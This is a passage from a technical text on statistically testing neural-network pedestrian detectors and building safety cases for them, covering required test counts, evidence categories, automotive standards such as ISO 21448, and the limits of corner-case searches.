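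$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\, s + z_{1-\beta}\, s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2 \quad\text{with}\quad s = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \ \text{ and }\ s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

where $p$ is the failure rate the developers expect, $p_0$ the highest acceptable rate, $\alpha$ the chance of rejecting a network that fails at rate $p$, and $\beta$ the chance of accepting one that fails at rate $p_0$. The values $z$ come from the normal distribution, and for a 5% chance of error $z$ is 1.645. If the limit is 1%, the expected rate is 0.5% and both chances are 5%, the tester needs about 3,130 tests. With 299 tests and no failures allowed, the same network would be rejected 78% of the time.

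Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) give a much larger figure for a single class. To check a developer's claim that the failure rate is 5%, give or take 0.5 percentage points, they require at least 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. They allow a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting it, which is very loose for a safety test. At those levels, Wiesbrock's formula gives only about 5,630 tests to distinguish 5% from 5.5%, or 8,880 if the test also checks whether the rate is lower than claimed. With the more usual 5% chance of each mistake, distinguishing 5% from 5.5% takes about 21,520 tests.

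The limit of 513 failures is a bigger problem than the number of tests. It is 5.5% of 9,326, the top of the claimed range, so a network with a true failure rate just above 5.5% would pass about half the time. The limit must be a smaller share of the tests to reject such networks more reliably. With 21,520 tests and 5% error levels, it would be about 1,128 failures, or 5.2%.

Wiesbrock and Großmann acknowledge that repeating their test in every class would take too many images, and suggest generating test data and using stratified sampling. A tester could also make fewer separate claims. For example, 299 failure-free tests, with cases sampled in proportion to how often they occur in operation, bound the *overall* failure rate below 1%. Testing a dozen especially dangerous groups separately, with the same kind of sampling within each group, would take another 3,588 tests. That is a small fraction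 of the 118,404 needed to test every class, but it provides no guarantee for the other classes.

Safety requirements are often much stricter than 1%. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that must detect 99.9999% of people on railway tracks. Bounding its miss rate below one in a million takes about three million failure-free tests with people on the track. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it infeasible to measure something like a miss rate on data that cover all real situations. They conclude that testers must limit the data while still covering the critical inputs. Such a set can help find defects, but it cannot replace the three million tests as evidence of a miss rate below one in a million.

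### From test results to a safety case

Developers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Burton begins with a contract under which the output must meet certain guarantees whenever the input meets certain assumptions. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to be a guarantee. A guarantee has to specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the network must detect them, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

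Nobody can check the contract for every possible input, so the safety case has to infer from a limited set of evidence that failures are rare enough. Burton divides the evidence into four categories:

1. Direct measurements of the failure rate.
2. Tests for particular weaknesses of the network. Burton includes both ontology coverage and the search for corner cases here.
3. Measures that catch errors during operation, such as comparing the camera's results with radar.
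4. Measures during development, such as improving the training data or narrowing the operating domain.

No single category is normally sufficient. In Burton's scheme, coverage and search strengthen the case for relying on a measured failure rate, but they don't replace the measurement. The table shows a possible argument for the pedestrian detector and the gaps in it, which are based largely on concerns raised by Abrecht and colleagues.

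| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The ontology lists the conditions that matter | Expert review, recordings of real traffic | Conditions that nobody has noticed |
| The tests include every relevant kind of scene | Semantic coverage | Differences within a class |
| The miss rate is below the limit | A stratified sample with weights | Wrong frequencies or labels, too few tests |
| The car can cope with the remaining misses | Tests on video, checks with other sensors | Misses that last, or that all sensors share |
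| The results stay valid | Monitoring of cars in use | New road users, ageing cameras |

The fourth claim needs separate evidence because a failure rate for single images doesn't show how failures follow one another. Suppose a detector misses people in 10% of video frames. If the misses are independent, it will miss a person in ten successive frames only once in ten billion sequences. But if it misses the same 10% of people in every frame, it will overlook them for the whole sequence. Both detectors have the same score on single images, but only the second is likely to cause a collision with a person. Burton notes that later processing can filter out scattered errors but has more difficulty with consecutive ones.

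Abrecht and colleagues group fourteen safety concerns by whether they arise from the open world, the data, the network or the evaluation. Several can make a good test result misleading. For example, the training and test sets may contain nearly identical frames from the same drive. Developers can also learn about a test set by repeatedly scoring new versions of the network on it, even if they never see the images. A safety case therefore needs to record who had access to the test data and how often they used it.

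The operating domain also changes. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and many datasets lack. If scooter riders grow from 0.1% to 2% of the people a car meets, and the detector misses 15% of them, their contribution to the overall miss rate rises from 0.015 to 0.3 percentage points. The developers can calculate this from the new frequency without repeating the tests if they recorded scooter riders as a separate class.

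### What standards require

ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring this kind of argument. This standard covers hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as built but is not good enough for the situation. According to Burton, it requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, as well as validation targets, which are measurable values that support the claim that the system meets the criterion. Developers choose these values for their own system. For example, a developer might set a limit on missed pedestrians per hour of driving as the criterion and a miss rate on a specified test set as one of the targets.

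The standard also addresses unknown scenarios. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use to check the risk estimate and identify new risks. Full coverage of an ontology alone cannot satisfy clause 11, because an ontology contains only known conditions.

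ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues, writing while it was still in preparation, report that the earlier version of their safety concerns helped inspire it. For aviation, Wiesbrock and Großmann cite EASA's guidance on design assurance for neural networks, which covers data validation and verification. They add that future standards are expected to use ontologies to judge whether training data are complete. That would make semantic coverage part of the evidence, but developers would still have to show that the proportions are right.

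### Why finding no failures proves little

A search for corner cases gives the safety case better evidence of a detector's weaknesses than of their absence. If the search finds that a detector misses people with umbrellas at dusk, and the tester confirms this on real photographs, the detector has that weakness. If the search finds nothing, the detector may be good or the search may have looked in the wrong places. Burton makes a similar point about black-box tests. They can reveal unknown conditions that cause failures, but the complexity of the domain and the nature of the network limit what they show about the remaining risk.

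A calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the search. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 60% of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance drops to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

A search that varies only brightness and blur may have just a 5% chance of finding a weakness in perceiving wheelchair users, if one exists. If the probability of that weakness was 50% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to only about 49%, however many millions of images the search has tried.

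If a system passes every test in a random sample, the sample's size sets an upper limit on the failure rate, such as 1% after 299 tests. A search sets no such limit, because it doesn't select images in proportion to how often they occur.

The tester can still use a search to improve the estimate. After confirming the failures with umbrellas, the tester makes "umbrella at dusk" a separate stratum, estimates how common it is, and draws a random sample from it. If people with umbrellas at dusk make up 0.5% of encounters and the detector misses 40% of them, they add 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The developers can then decide whether to retrain the network, rely on another sensor or restrict where the car may drive.

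A tester can learn more from a search that finds no weaknesses by measuring how often the search finds weaknesses that are known to exist. One way is to train several networks without any images of wheelchair users, confirm that they miss such people, and run the search on each network. If the search finds the weakness in 18 of 20 networks, finding nothing in the real detector is fairly good evidence that the detector doesn't have that weakness. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds of weakness, for which the tester would have to repeat the trial.
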